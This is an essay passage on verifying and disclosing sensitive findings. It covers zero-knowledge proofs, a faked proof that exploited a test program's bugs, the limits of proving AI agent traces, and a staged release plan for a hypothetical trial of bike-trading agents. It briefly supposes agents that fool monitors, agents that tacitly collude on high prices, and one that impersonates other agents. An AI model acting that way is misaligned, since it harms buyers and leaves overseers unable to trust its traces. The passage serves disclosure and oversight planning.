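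A zero-knowledge proof seems to avoid the need for a trusted auditor. It lets readers verify a statement about secret data without seeing the data. *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) describes how Google used one in March 2026. Its researchers had found a way for future quantum computers to break the cryptography behind most cryptocurrencies with fewer computing resources, and they wanted to warn people without publishing instructions. They wrote a program that tested their secret design on 9,024 random inputs and checked what resources it needed. The proof showed that the program had run and the design had passed.

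Two weeks later, Trail of Bits published a proof for a fake design that appeared to beat Google's on every measure. The design exploited bugs in the testing program, and Google's verification code accepted the proof. Google has since fixed the bugs, which don't undermine its scientific claims. The proof guaranteed only that the testing program ran, so readers were also relying on the program being correct.

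Google's design didn't stay secret for long either. Gidney (2026) reports in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* that André Schrottenloher, a researcher in France, matched it about two months after the announcement by combining ideas from the team's earlier papers. Gidney, who made the original discovery, now favours open publication. He argues that announcing a secret draws people to the problem, makes a solution easier to find because they know one exists, and lets criminals know whom to threaten. A developer could face the same problem if it announced that its agents had found a way to fool monitors but kept the method secret, since others would know there was something to look for.

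For agents built on language models, current proofs can cover only small parts of a run. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) describes a way to prove that an agent's recorded output matches the output of a rerun without revealing either, though someone still has to do the rerun honestly. For outputs of about 4,000 characters, this proof takes about 73,000 constraints, a measure of the size of the proof's calculation, while proving the model's own computation would take around 10 billion. *VET Your Agent* (2025) recommends such proofs for an agent's smaller tools but not for the language model at its core. Secure hardware can handle large models, but users then have to trust the chip's manufacturer. At best, either method can prove that a particular model wrote a trace, but not that the trace is faithful.

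### Dividing up one release

Suppose a university and an online marketplace run a four-week trial in which 300 agents trade second-hand bikes for volunteers. The agents run on an open-weight model, so the researchers have all the raw reasoning. During the trial, several selling agents settle on the same high prices without any visible agreement, and one agent discovers that it can post messages under other agents' names.

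A random sample of transcripts is better for the public than the most dramatic ones, which would give a distorted picture of the trial. Auditors can have the rest. The sample should include the owners' price limits, because they are out of date by then and readers need them to recognise a bluff. It should leave out distinctive details of the bikes that could identify the sellers. The impersonation flaw needs a fix before anyone outside the marketplace reads about it. The transcripts of the high-priced sales should go to the competition authority early, since publishing the sellers' reasoning while they are still trading could help others get high prices the same way.

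| Material | Audience | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Live reasoning | The trial's safety monitor | During each sale |
| Code of the short programs that bind both sides to a deal | The two agents in that sale | Before they commit |
| Hashes of all transcripts, without addresses or payment details | Everyone | At the end of each day |
| An owner's own instructions and the agent's reasoning | That owner | After each sale |
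| The impersonation flaw and the transcripts that reveal it | The marketplace | Immediately |
| The same flaw and transcripts, without personal details | Everyone | 30 days after a fix is available |
| Full transcripts of the high-priced sales | The competition authority and an independent auditor | As soon as the researchers notice the pattern |
| Average prices and the share of agents that bluffed | Everyone | One month after the trial |
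| All transcripts, without names or contact details | Researchers who agree not to share them or train models on them | Three months after the trial |
| 100 random sales with full reasoning, where both owners consent | Everyone | Six months after the trial, once owners have had time to change their agents' habits |
| Addresses and payment details | Nobody | Deleted once the bikes and payments have arrived |
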